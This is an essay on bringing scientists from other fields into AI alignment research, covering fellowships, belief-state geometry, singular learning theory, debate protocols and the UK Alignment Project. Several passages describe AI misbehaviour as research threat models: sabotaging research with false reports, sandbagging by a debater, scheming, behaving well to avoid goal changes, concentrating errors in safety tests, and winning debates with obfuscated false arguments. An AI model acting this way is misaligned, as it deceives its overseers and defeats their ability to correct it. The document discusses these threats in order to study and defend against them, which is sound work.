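Someone who works on an easy problem because they expect it to help with a hard one is making a prediction that other people can check. Goodfellow's hope for the toy problem was such a prediction, and it had largely failed by 2018, when the best defences did not carry over to other kinds of change. Anyone who continued after that needed a new reason, such as the one Salvatore and colleagues give. To make the check stricter, researchers could write down in advance which harder task their method should improve, and a different group could run the test.

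It also matters whether people who work on the harder problem use the results. Gilmer and colleagues found nobody using the standard rules to secure a real system. Debate, which Wentworth assigns to Bob, has done better. Kenton and colleagues used it to train a model, and it kept the model from exploiting a weaker judge. Wentworth could answer that the model was far from superhuman.

Researchers who have chosen a problem for good reasons should be able to say what would make them give it up. ARC, for example, has said it might change direction if its conjecture proved false. Researchers studying adversarial examples had no such rule, and most of the papers on Carlini's list came after the 2018 critique, although some probably followed its advice.

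Wentworth's claim about recruits could also be tested, though so far it rests only on personal experience. A funder could pay physics postdocs and typical newcomers to work on the same hard problems for six months, then have judges assess the results without knowing who wrote them. But the judges would need to recognise progress on problems like Eliciting Latent Knowledge, and even ARC, which posed that problem, found this hard when it awarded its prizes.

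## Fellowships that pair scientists with mentors

Wentworth wanted the field to recruit people with the skills of a physics postdoc. Several fellowships already do this, and they pair each recruit with a mentor instead of offering a list of problems. Someone writing a list doesn't know who will read it, but a mentor who works on alignment can ask a newcomer what they do well, suggest a problem that calls for it, and change the problem if it proves too vague or too hard. The mentor also knows the competing research agendas and can help the newcomer see why the problem matters.

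Matthew Clarke, for example, moved from biomedical research to a fellowship project on interpretability in 2024. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to break a network's internal activity into separate features, ideally one for each concept. Clarke studied which features are active at the same time and found that they are far from independent. The project suited a scientist experienced in careful data analysis, but a biologist would be unlikely to think of it from reading Ngo's or Dai's list.

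### How PIBBSS makes a match

Clarke's fellowship was PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). The organisation that runs it is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. It looks for researchers in fields that study complex or intelligent behaviour, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics and political theory, usually with a doctorate or well into one.

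Applicants to PIBBSS send a CV and a short personal statement, but don't need a project. Those who pass this stage have several interviews, in which they discuss their interests, develop a proposal and find a mentor. About 20 fellows then work on their projects for three months. The current cohort is in Cape Town until February 2027, and its fellows receive accommodation and $3,000 a month. More than 73 people have completed the fellowship since 2022.

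PIBBSS's first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows were philosophers, four came from physics and complex systems, four from brain science and three from biology. The fellows spent six weeks reading about AI risk before they started. The organisers judged that at least six to ten made interesting progress, and that the fellowship made a real difference to twelve, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment.

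They also described what went wrong. Fellows produced few finished results, partly because academic careers reward papers, which take a long time to produce. Projects about current AI systems suffered because the fellows didn't know enough machine learning and the organisers couldn't teach it quickly. The fellowship also attracted few people from law, political theory or institutional economics.

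By 2024 the fellows were more senior and worked more on existing AI systems. Six of the eight mentors who gave PIBBSS a rating scored the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher. This is encouraging, but the mentors had helped choose and guide the projects they rated. Mentors can state a problem clearly, match it to a fellow's expertise and link it to safety, but their satisfaction is a poor substitute for an agreed test of success.

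### How MATS selects

MATS is much larger, and there the mentors usually bring the project, or at least the agenda. Applicants choose which mentors' "streams" to apply to. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026, when the programme had about 100 mentors.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
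| Reached the mentors' streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS welcomes technical researchers with no experience of machine learning, according to its call for winter 2027. But its selection formula for empirical research puts them at a disadvantage. A language model scores each application, and MATS combines the scores as

> 0.50 × *m* × research + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills,

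where *m* is 1 for research experience close to the stream's topic, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. Suppose two applicants score 8 out of 10 on everything, but one has worked in the stream's area and the other in a distant field. The first gets 8 and the second gets 2.4 + 4 = 6.4, a fifth less.

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* compared this formula with the mentors' own choices among 480 finalists. Weights fitted to those choices gave mathematical skill more than three times its official weight and machine learning engineering none. A good mathematician may therefore interest the mentors more than the formula implies, but has to get past the formula first. The discount for distant experience matched the mentors' choices well, but those choices don't show that scientists from distant fields would have done worse work.

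Applications are a poor guide to performance. MATS (2026) found that in three earlier cohorts, applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted admission but not later performance.

### The limit on mentors

The summer 2026 programme had about 22 applicants and slightly more than one place for every mentor. MATS used its formula to cut the pool to a number the streams could review, so mentors never read most applicants' work. The streams then ranked 63 people who went on the waiting list instead of getting an offer.

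MATS has less trouble finding willing mentors than finding people it considers good enough to supervise and who have the time. It accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent of applicants for winter 2026.

After its first year, PIBBSS also called mentorship "scarce in the field" and considered using less of it. Fellows could help one another, work with junior AI researchers, or take on projects defined more fully in advance. The last option would move the programme back towards offering a list of well-posed problems. One-to-one matching can get around the lack of such problems, but every one or two newcomers need an experienced researcher's time.

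Former fellows can become mentors, and a longer programme lets each scientist and mentor accomplish more together. PrincInt and the Fields Institute in Toronto have jointly advertised two-year positions there for mathematicians, because some mathematical questions take much longer than a summer.

### Guessing a hidden state

Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, produced one of the clearest results to come out of these programmes. Shai was a PIBBSS affiliate, and Riechers was a MATS scholar for a time. They used computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study how predictable chaotic systems are, to predict what they would find inside a language model.

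The theory starts with a source of symbols whose internal state is hidden. In the simplest example from Shai's forum post, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), the source repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. It has three hidden states, one for each step in the cycle. Such a source is a hidden Markov process, meaning its next symbol and next state depend only on its current state.

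To an observer who knows these rules but starts watching at an unknown moment, the three states are equally likely. If the first digit is a 1, either a 1 was due, or a random digit was due and happened to be 1. The first explanation is twice as likely as the second, so there is a two-thirds chance that a random digit comes next and a one-third chance that a 0 does.

In general, let *b*ᵢ be the observer's belief in state *i*, and let *T*ᵢⱼ be the probability that a source in state *i* emits the observed symbol and moves to state *j*. Then

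> new belief in *j* = Σᵢ *b*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σₖ *b*ᵢ*T*ᵢₖ.

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways to arrive in *j* while emitting that symbol, and dividing by the denominator makes the beliefs add up to 1.

| Digits seen | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random digit is due | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
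| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for the digit after it. That second digit is certain to be a 0 after 0, 1, but is a 0 only a quarter of the time after 1, 0. A predictor that remembered only its forecast for the next digit would treat the two cases alike and predict worse one step later. Developers train language models only to predict the next token, but a model that does this as well as possible at every step has to keep track of the whole belief.

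### The fractal

A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty and the centre for complete ignorance. In the example above, the observer's belief can reach only a few of these points.

In the paper that followed the forum post, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) mainly used a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

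An observer of this process can never be certain which state it is in. After the letters A, A, the belief in the A state is about 97 per cent. After A, B, the beliefs in the three states are about 36, 59 and 5 per cent, and after B, A they are about 59, 36 and 5 per cent. Each new letter squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. There are three letters, so there are nine copies after two steps and 27 after three. The points that the belief can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

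The team could calculate this pattern before examining any network. They then trained a small transformer to predict the next letter in strings from Mess3, without giving it any information about the hidden states. At the last layer, the network represents each string as a list of 64 numbers. For every string, the team knew both these numbers and the correct belief. They used linear regression to fit each of the belief's three probabilities as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers plus a constant. When they applied the fitted formula to all the strings and plotted the results, the fractal appeared.

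A flexible enough method can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually over training. A formula fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the correct beliefs among the strings, the formula placed every string at the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, a linear formula converts the probabilities of the next letter into the full belief. The network needs those probabilities to do its task, so the fractal alone does not show that it tracks anything more.

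The team therefore trained another network on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. In this process, many different beliefs give the same forecast for the next bit. The network still represented these beliefs separately, and its forecasts explained only 31 per cent of the variation in the distances between them. But the regression worked only when the team combined the numbers from all the layers, which gave it more inputs. The team's explanation is that distinctions that don't affect the next bit are no longer necessary in the last layer.

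### From toy networks to language models

Shai and Riechers founded a research organisation, Simplex, to continue this work. Simplex (2025) tested how a network guesses which of several sources its data comes from. The researchers trained networks on flips of coins with different biases, then showed them flips of a fair coin. The theory predicts that forecasts will get worse at first, because a few early heads make a biased coin look likely, and the networks' forecasts did.

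Real text has many things going on at once, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) mixed five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. A network that tracked every combination would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need 5 × 2 = 10. The networks used about 10. Early in training, they tended to track the processes separately even when the processes were not quite independent and separate tracking made their predictions worse. If large models do the same, their internal structure may be simple enough to understand. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two processes that influence each other. A linear formula recovered the beliefs about both almost perfectly.

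The most important follow-up used ordinary language models not trained on such data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 20,000-letter strings from 40 artificial processes. The models learned to predict the letters from the string itself. Regression then recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

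These scores make the result look a little stronger than it is. Even strings with almost no structure gave fairly high scores for most kinds of process, so part of a network's score may come just from representing the last few letters. The difference between structured and unstructured strings is better evidence, and it tended to be larger for the processes where the theory predicted a larger difference. For two of the four families of processes, the models' internal numbers also contained more information about the belief than the next-letter probabilities could explain.

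Balcells and colleagues then changed the models' internal numbers to those for a different belief. The models' predictions followed the new belief, but inserting a random belief had no comparable effect. This is evidence that the models use the beliefs, though the effect could come from the part of a belief that determines the next letter.

### From belief geometry to safety

This problem meets the first three conditions very well. The theory makes a definite prediction, anybody can check it, and the problem required exactly what a physicist trained in computational mechanics knew. It also gives a precise meaning, in a narrow setting, to the question of how to tell what a neural network believes, which stopped the philosopher in the honesty example.

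But the researchers could find these beliefs only because they had written the process themselves and could calculate the correct answer for every string. Nobody knows the hidden process behind English text. A company that wanted to read a model's beliefs about whether its code contains a backdoor would have correct answers for fitting the regression only in cases that people already understand. ARC described a similar difficulty in Eliciting Latent Knowledge.

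The beliefs are also about what a source of text will produce next rather than what is true. A model continuing a conspiracy theorist's essay should predict false sentences. Its internal numbers could represent the essay's likely course perfectly without showing whether the model has any view of the facts.

Simplex's work suggests a more promising link. A model trained on text by many kinds of people has to infer which kind of character is speaking. If developers could read that inference from the model's internal activity, they might notice that it had started writing as a deceptive character before it did anything harmful. Shai's original post listed "sleeper agents", models that behave well until something triggers them, among the things the theory might help study. All the follow-ups described above still use artificial processes, so the link remains a hope. By the standard of Gao's agenda,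 which is to understand networks fully, this is real progress, but it would not satisfy a researcher who wants results on current safety problems.

The result also owes less to matchmaking than it seems to. Shai began the work on a separate grant and continued it as a PIBBSS affiliate, a position for people who can already work independently. He and Riechers brought their own theory to alignment, and they needed money, time and colleagues more than help finding a problem. MATS lists the paper by Shai, Marzen and colleagues as its fellow's work, and Shai credits PIBBSS, so adding up the two programmes' achievements counts it twice.

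Shai and Riechers, two experts from other fields, have turned their own method into a source of problems for later newcomers. Both have mentored fellows at MATS and PIBBSS, and Andrew Lee did his part of the experiments on language models as a MATS fellow. The UK's Alignment Project has also awarded a grant for the work.

### Singular learning theory

Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, followed a similar path. He brought singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed, to alignment research. Ordinary statistics assumes that different parameter settings give a model different behaviour, but in a neural network many settings produce the same behaviour. The set of best settings has corners and crossings, called singularities, which algebraic geometers study.

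Watanabe showed that, for large *n*, the regions of parameter settings that *n* examples favour are those with a low value of approximately

> *nL* + λ ln *n*,

where *L* is the average error of the best setting in the region and λ measures how complicated the region is. A small λ means that many nearby settings work almost as well. Suppose one region has *L* = 0.11 and λ = 2, and another has *L* = 0.10 and λ = 10. The simpler region wins until there are about 7,100 examples. After that, the more accurate one wins, and the network's favoured solution changes abruptly.

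Timaeus, an organisation founded in 2023 to apply the theory to alignment and since merged into Resolution, looks for such changes while a network trains. Its researchers estimated λ throughout small transformers' training and found stages that often matched changes in what the networks could do. This could help developers notice when a system acquires a dangerous tendency, but they would have to distinguish that change from harmless ones. Watanabe's formula describes an idealised learner, and it is unclear how closely ordinary training follows it.

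Murfet's work has also helped other mathematicians enter the field. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked out further terms of Watanabe's formula as a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. The organisers thought he might not have moved into alignment research without the fellowship. He had a clear mathematical problem that suited a specialist because Murfet, also an outsider, had spent years connecting the mathematics with neural networks.

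### The fellows nobody writes about

PIBBSS and MATS have about 600 alumni between them, though some people may have done both. With that many alumni, a few would probably have impressive results even if the fellowships made no difference. The best cases show that outside experts can succeed, but not how often they do.

The first PIBBSS review comes closest to giving a success rate. The organisers, who were judging their own programme, estimated that six to ten of 20 fellows made interesting progress, so as many as 14 did not. They didn't say what those fellows had tried or why it failed. Somebody planning to bring ecologists into alignment would learn more from five projects that failed for the same reason than from another success.

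MATS has better figures on careers. It has 527 alumni and says that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. But the figure doesn't measure whether their work is useful, and it includes the many fellows who already knew machine learning. Applicants to such programmes also already want to work in the field, and some would have entered it anyway.

In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni about what had helped them, 32 of the 123 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. A stronger CV helps the fellow more than it helps alignment, unless the fellow is better at the resulting job than the person who would otherwise have been hired.

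MATS could learn more about the fellowship's effect by following the 63 people on its 2026 waiting list. Mentors ranked them too, so they probably resemble the 126 who received offers. If most of them are doing alignment research as good as the fellows' in three years, the fellowship mattered less than its alumni believe.

### The pivot penalty

There is much better evidence on what usually happens when researchers change subject. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied about 26 million scientific papers, as well as patents. They scored each paper on how far the journals it cites differ from those its authors had cited before, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. They then checked whether the paper was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year.

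About 7 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work reached this group, but only about 2 per cent of those furthest from it. The decline was steady, appeared in nearly every field, and had grown over five decades. It also affected experienced researchers and teams. Papers about COVID-19 were heavily cited during the pandemic, but those by scientists who had moved far from their earlier work still did worse than those by scientists who had moved less.

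Alignment research, like pandemic research, is now drawing in people from distant fields because of a sudden demand for work. The average newcomer will probably do less influential work than they would have done in their own field, at least at first.

The study applies less well to a few ambitious projects in a young field. Citations measure attention from other researchers, not how much the work reduces risk. Newcomers to alignment also compete with fewer specialists who have decades of experience. And a low average matters less to a funder who hopes that 20 fellows will produce one new line of research.

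The study's measure of distance may also explain why some outsiders do well. Shai, Riechers and Murfet changed their subject but kept their methods and still cited much of the literature they knew. By this measure, they moved less far than a physicist who gives up physics and learns to run standard machine learning experiments. To reduce the penalty, a fellowship could look for projects that need a newcomer's existing skills, as PIBBSS tries to do.

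Solvers in the InnoCentive contests benefited from being outside a problem's field, but someone else had already defined the problem for them. Scientists who change fields usually have to choose the question too, and they may not know which questions are worth asking or what others have tried. Being new to the field probably hurts them most at this stage, which is also when a mentor can help most.

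## The UK government's Alignment Project

A fellowship can take only as many newcomers as its mentors can supervise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches risks from advanced AI, wanted problems that established experts could start on with less help. In May 2025, its alignment team published an agenda explaining how it planned to produce them. The team takes a promising method for making AI safe, writes out the argument that the method works, and marks every step that nobody can yet support. It then tries to restate these gaps as problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, and to pay experts in those fields to solve them. In July 2025, the institute launched a fund for this purpose, the Alignment Project, with a separate list of problems for each discipline.

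### From a safety case to a list of problems

Engineers in safety-critical industries write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Nobody can yet write a convincing one for an AI system more capable than its overseers. The institute therefore writes safety case sketches, outlines of the argument with the unproved steps marked as gaps.

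*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that uses its own AI system for research. The system might sabotage the work by reporting false results. One copy of the system answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a report, and starts afresh. The company has used debate to train the system to be honest. To show that the system is safe, the developers would have to defend four claims.

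| Claim | Main gap | Fields that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play nearly as well as possible | A debater may hold back its best moves so that training never reinforces them | Learning theory, interpretability |
| Debaters that play this well are honest in all but a few cases | Some false arguments are infeasible to refute, and human judges make systematic errors | Complexity theory, cognitive science |
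| The system stays as honest in use as it was in training | Questions in use may differ from those in training | Learning theory |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | The system may choose where its errors fall | Software verification |

The last gap matters because an average error rate doesn't show where the errors occur. A system's 100 mistakes in 10,000 tasks may do little harm if they fall at random, but a lot if the system concentrates them all in the experiments that test whether it is safe.

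The gap in the first row shows how a sketch can make a vague problem more definite. Many researchers worry that a capable system will scheme, meaning that it will behave well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, but they disagree on how to define scheming. Buhl and colleagues argue that developers need only evidence that the system isn't passing up a large reward, not a definition. For example, developers could freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, it was probably not holding much back.

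A sketch also includes the reasons each such replacement should be good enough, which nobody gave in the first section's honesty example. These reasons provide the link to safety that most earlier lists left to the reader, although the link is only as strong as the rest of the argument. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

The sketch may also be incomplete. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) points out that honest debaters can still reveal information in the debate that they shouldn't. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that work on alignment safety cases has moved away from the engineering it borrows from. Safety engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers mostly use one to justify a finished system.

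### An argument that nobody can refute

The most developed of these problems is the one for complexity theorists. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question, and look for rules of debate that settle a hard question with only a few queries to the oracle.

This avoids the difficulty Aaronson saw in applying the theorem IP = PSPACE to human values. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theorem no longer holds in general when the computation includes a black box, but that the corresponding theorem about debate still holds. Theorists can therefore prove how often a judge must consult people without first defining what people value.

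In the original form of debate, Alice supports her answer with several smaller claims. Bob picks one he thinks is false, Alice supports it with still smaller claims, and they continue until a person can check a single claim directly. The original theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues found that debaters with ordinary computing limits could win with an obfuscated argument, which is false and easy to produce but infeasible to refute.

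Their standard example uses prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that a 300-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a feasible way to find them. The smaller factor has at most about 150 digits. Alice divides the candidates into ten ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which.

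Bob has to guess which claim is false, and nine times out of ten he picks a true one. Even if he guesses correctly, Alice divides the range that claim covers into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. He needs about 150 correct guesses in a row to reach the factor, so his chance of winning is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. Training would teach the system that this kind of lie works.

### Probabilities instead of objections

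Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's job in prover-estimator debate. He no longer has to find the false claim:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and supports it with several smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for Alice's answer and for each of the claims.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until a person can check one directly.
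5. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses the same amount if she didn't. In earlier rounds, the rules compare Bob's probability with what his next set of probabilities implies.

In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a probability of 0.9 and "the number is prime" a probability of 0. Suppose that a person could check the claims after one round. If Alice says that 0.9 is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1, but the tenth time she loses 0.9. On average she gets

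> 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice does no better by saying that 0.9 is too high. She can't gain from a flaw that she can't find herself, so the obfuscated argument no longer helps her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, an estimator with not much more computing power than she has can limit her gain to almost nothing in this way.

But suppose the number really is prime and Bob gives the same probabilities. He is completely wrong about Alice's answer but wrong by only 0.1 about each claim. Alice can expose only this small error, and if he does the same in the next round, it shrinks to 0.01. The rules can't distinguish her honest argument from the obfuscated one, so they reject both.

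Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if it meets the following condition for every ε:

> If the probability of each supporting claim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρε.

For simple arguments, ρ is the number of claims Alice says are true, divided by the number of those claims that would have to be false to overturn her conclusion.

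| Alice's argument | False claims needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 claims are true | 1 | 10 |
| Most of 99 studies support a drug, since 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| Most of 90 studies support a drug, since 60 do | 15 | 4 |

The last argument can tolerate some error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the same of many arguments in science and law. A mathematical proof fails if one step is wrong, so they suggest checking proofs by computer rather than by debate. The need for stability limits debate's usefulness more than its safety, because when Alice can't find a stable argument, people miss a correct answer but don't accept a false one.

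### What complexity theorists did next

The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists ten questions about improving debate, most of them about this protocol. Some are precisely defined. For example, the amount of computation the estimator needs depends on several factors, such as the number of claims in each round, and theorists can try to remove one of these factors or prove that it is necessary. Another question is how to find the estimator. The proof shows that a suitable one exists, but the procedure it uses would take exponential time. The institute thinks this is probably unavoidable and would like a proof or a counterexample.

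The paper also left open whether its definition of stability was the right one. Three theorists from other institutions, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found that the definition had caused an error in the main theorem. The original definition limited how much the probability of one claim could change given the others, while the corrected one considers the probability of each claim separately. The three became co-authors, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026.

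They also noticed that the stability parameter ρ is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known to theorists who study how many bits of an input an algorithm must read. Aaronson had defined an essentially equivalent quantity in a 2008 paper on quantum computing.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this connection to design a simpler protocol. Alice again supports her answer with smaller claims and says which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

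Suppose Alice says that 60 of 90 studies support a drug, when fewer than half do. At least 15 of her 60 claims must be false, so if Bob picks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. With four layers of such claims, his chance of picking a false claim at every layer is at least (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. If he repeated the process about 1,200 times, he would have a 99 per cent chance of catching her. Checking everything would mean judging 90⁴, or about 66 million, claims.

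The new protocol gives a guarantee for every individual question. The July paper had offered one only on average, which its authors believed was necessary. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking people questions. Any such protocol needs about ρ^*d* questions, where ρ is the sensitivity of each step in the best argument for an answer and *d* is the number of layers in that argument. To do better, theorists would have to assume something about how people judge. The institute's question about stability now has a fairly complete answer within this model.

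This is the best evidence so far that the method works. The institute identified a gap and restated it in terms that complexity theorists recognised. Theorists from outside the institute then corrected its attempt and improved on it. But the Alignment Project didn't pay for this work. A grant to Aaronson from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supported Li, and an institute of the US National Science Foundation supported Xun. The theorists also had close contact with someone who already knew the problem, because Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, who had helped invent the first protocol, co-authored the second.

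Other theorists have found questions here that matter to their own field. Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers worked with Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues on *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which examines how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. For a problem that a circuit of *s* gates can solve, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates. The paper also shows that proving slightly higher reading requirements for certain problems would yield new results about circuit size, a central and very hard subject in complexity theory. This gives theorists a good reason to study debate, but it could also draw them towards questions that matter more to the study of circuits than to AI.

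All of these theorems leave open whether training will produce debaters that play as the proofs require. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should make learning central to the subject, because earlier work assumed that an AI system could already solve the problem. The first claim in the safety case sketch is that training will produce such debaters, and it is less developed than the second claim.

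### Questions for economists and psychologists

The Alignment Project's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes a question about how to reward an agent whose abilities are unknown. Suppose a firm pays a salesman half of the profit he brings in. The firm knows of one method he could use, which would earn £100 and take £10 worth of effort, leaving him £40 better off. He may know other methods that the firm doesn't, but he will choose one only if it leaves him at least £40 better off, so it must earn at least £80. The firm keeps the other half of the profit, so it gets at least £40 on average whichever method he chooses.

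The economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that sharing contracts of this kind give the best such guarantee, assuming that nothing the agent can do would severely harm the firm. Suppose instead that the salesman finds a gamble that earns £200 half the time and loses £1 million the other half. If he shares the profits but not the losses, he expects to make £50 from it, so he will take it. The Alignment Project asks for the best arrangement when an AI system might have options like this, given that making the system safer may also make it less useful.

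An economist could start on this question immediately and would recognize a good theorem. The link to safety is weaker, because it depends on an AI system responding to rewards roughly as the salesman responds to pay. A developer can also change the system's goals through further training, which no employer can do to an employee. A system that understood this might behave well only to avoid having its goals changed. The project lists this as a separate problem.

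The Alignment Project's *Cognitive Science* takes up a question the theorists left open, which is whether arguments judged by people are stable. Prover-estimator debate works only if they are, but this may be impossible to prove. The institute therefore wants experiments on how small changes to a debate affect its outcome. A psychologist might show two groups the same debate, with one minor piece of evidence altered for the second group, and count how often the verdicts differ. If they differ often, debate will reject many correct answers on that subject. The institute knew of no earlier work on this, and the experiment meets all four conditions about as well as Irving and Askell's questions did.

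### Ten times as many theorists

In its 2025 agenda, UK AISI said that existing problems alone could occupy about ten times as many alignment theorists as the field then had. It thought that most of them could be understood separately, without a full picture of the safety case. But it acknowledged that many of the open problems it listed were "not concrete enough to work on yet".

The lists make it hard to believe that every field has enough definite problems for both statements to be true. The complexity theory list has detailed questions about debate because the institute's own staff worked on debate. When it launched the lists, the Alignment Project acknowledged that some areas had much less detail for this reason and said it hoped to fill them in later. Even the complexity list ends with a request for entirely new approaches to alignment, with no examples of what to work on. Another of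 its problems is to prove ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, which ARC doubts mathematicians could do.

One item for theorists is to extend threshold theorems to ordinary language. In computing, these theorems show how to get a reliable result from unreliable parts, for instance by repeating a calculation and correcting the errors. To prove one about natural-language arguments, a theorist would first have to define what counts as a part and when two parts fail independently. Those definitions could take years to work out and would be much of the result.

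A commenter doubted that debate would succeed but was glad that it led to problems of wider use. The commenter divided the problems into theorems about debate and attempts to make vague ideas of limited scope precise, but thought that some ideas were too large to define first and apply later. One was systematic human error, because every error is systematic in a sufficiently detailed model of people. The institute's team replied with a narrower version, which assumes that people are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions. The task is then to design a debate that reports uncertainty whenever errors on that share could change the answer. This still requires a large assumption about people, but a theorist can work with it.

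Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and advises the Alignment Project, says on its website that making the goals of alignment concrete will itself take a great deal of research. This supports the diagnosis that the important problems can't yet be stated, but it also suggests that experts can be paid to work on stating them.

### The first sixty grants

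The call for proposals welcomed people "just beginning to explore" the subject, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, also looked for outsiders himself, inviting experts in software verification to a meeting in London through a chat forum for users of the proof language Lean (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). When somebody asked, "Why complexity theory?", Irving could answer with a link to the list.

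UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, including their explanations of how the work would make AI safer. Expert reviewers then assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 grants, about one for every 13 applications. The recipients came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

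The fund started with just over £15 million, and new partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. This is a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

The number of applications shows that many academics will propose alignment research if they can get funding, but not how many found a listed problem that suited them, because the fund also accepted projects on other questions. Some grants also went to people already well established in AI safety, such as Yoshua Bengio, through his organisation LawZero. Two grants to people from other fields give a better idea of how the lists worked.

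Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect what people do. The economics list recommends their earlier work under two of its headings, so the institute evidently wanted their methods. Part of their project is about how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and another part is about what they call memory design. A developer can decide what an AI system remembers, which an employer can't do with a worker, and this may offer ways to influence the system's behaviour that economists have never had to consider.

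The list mentions memory only in passing, as one way to model a system that is unsure whether it is in training. Bergemann and Morris therefore worked on the institute's general subject but chose their own question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* notes that they have already written a paper on how to encourage honesty and obedience in agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown.

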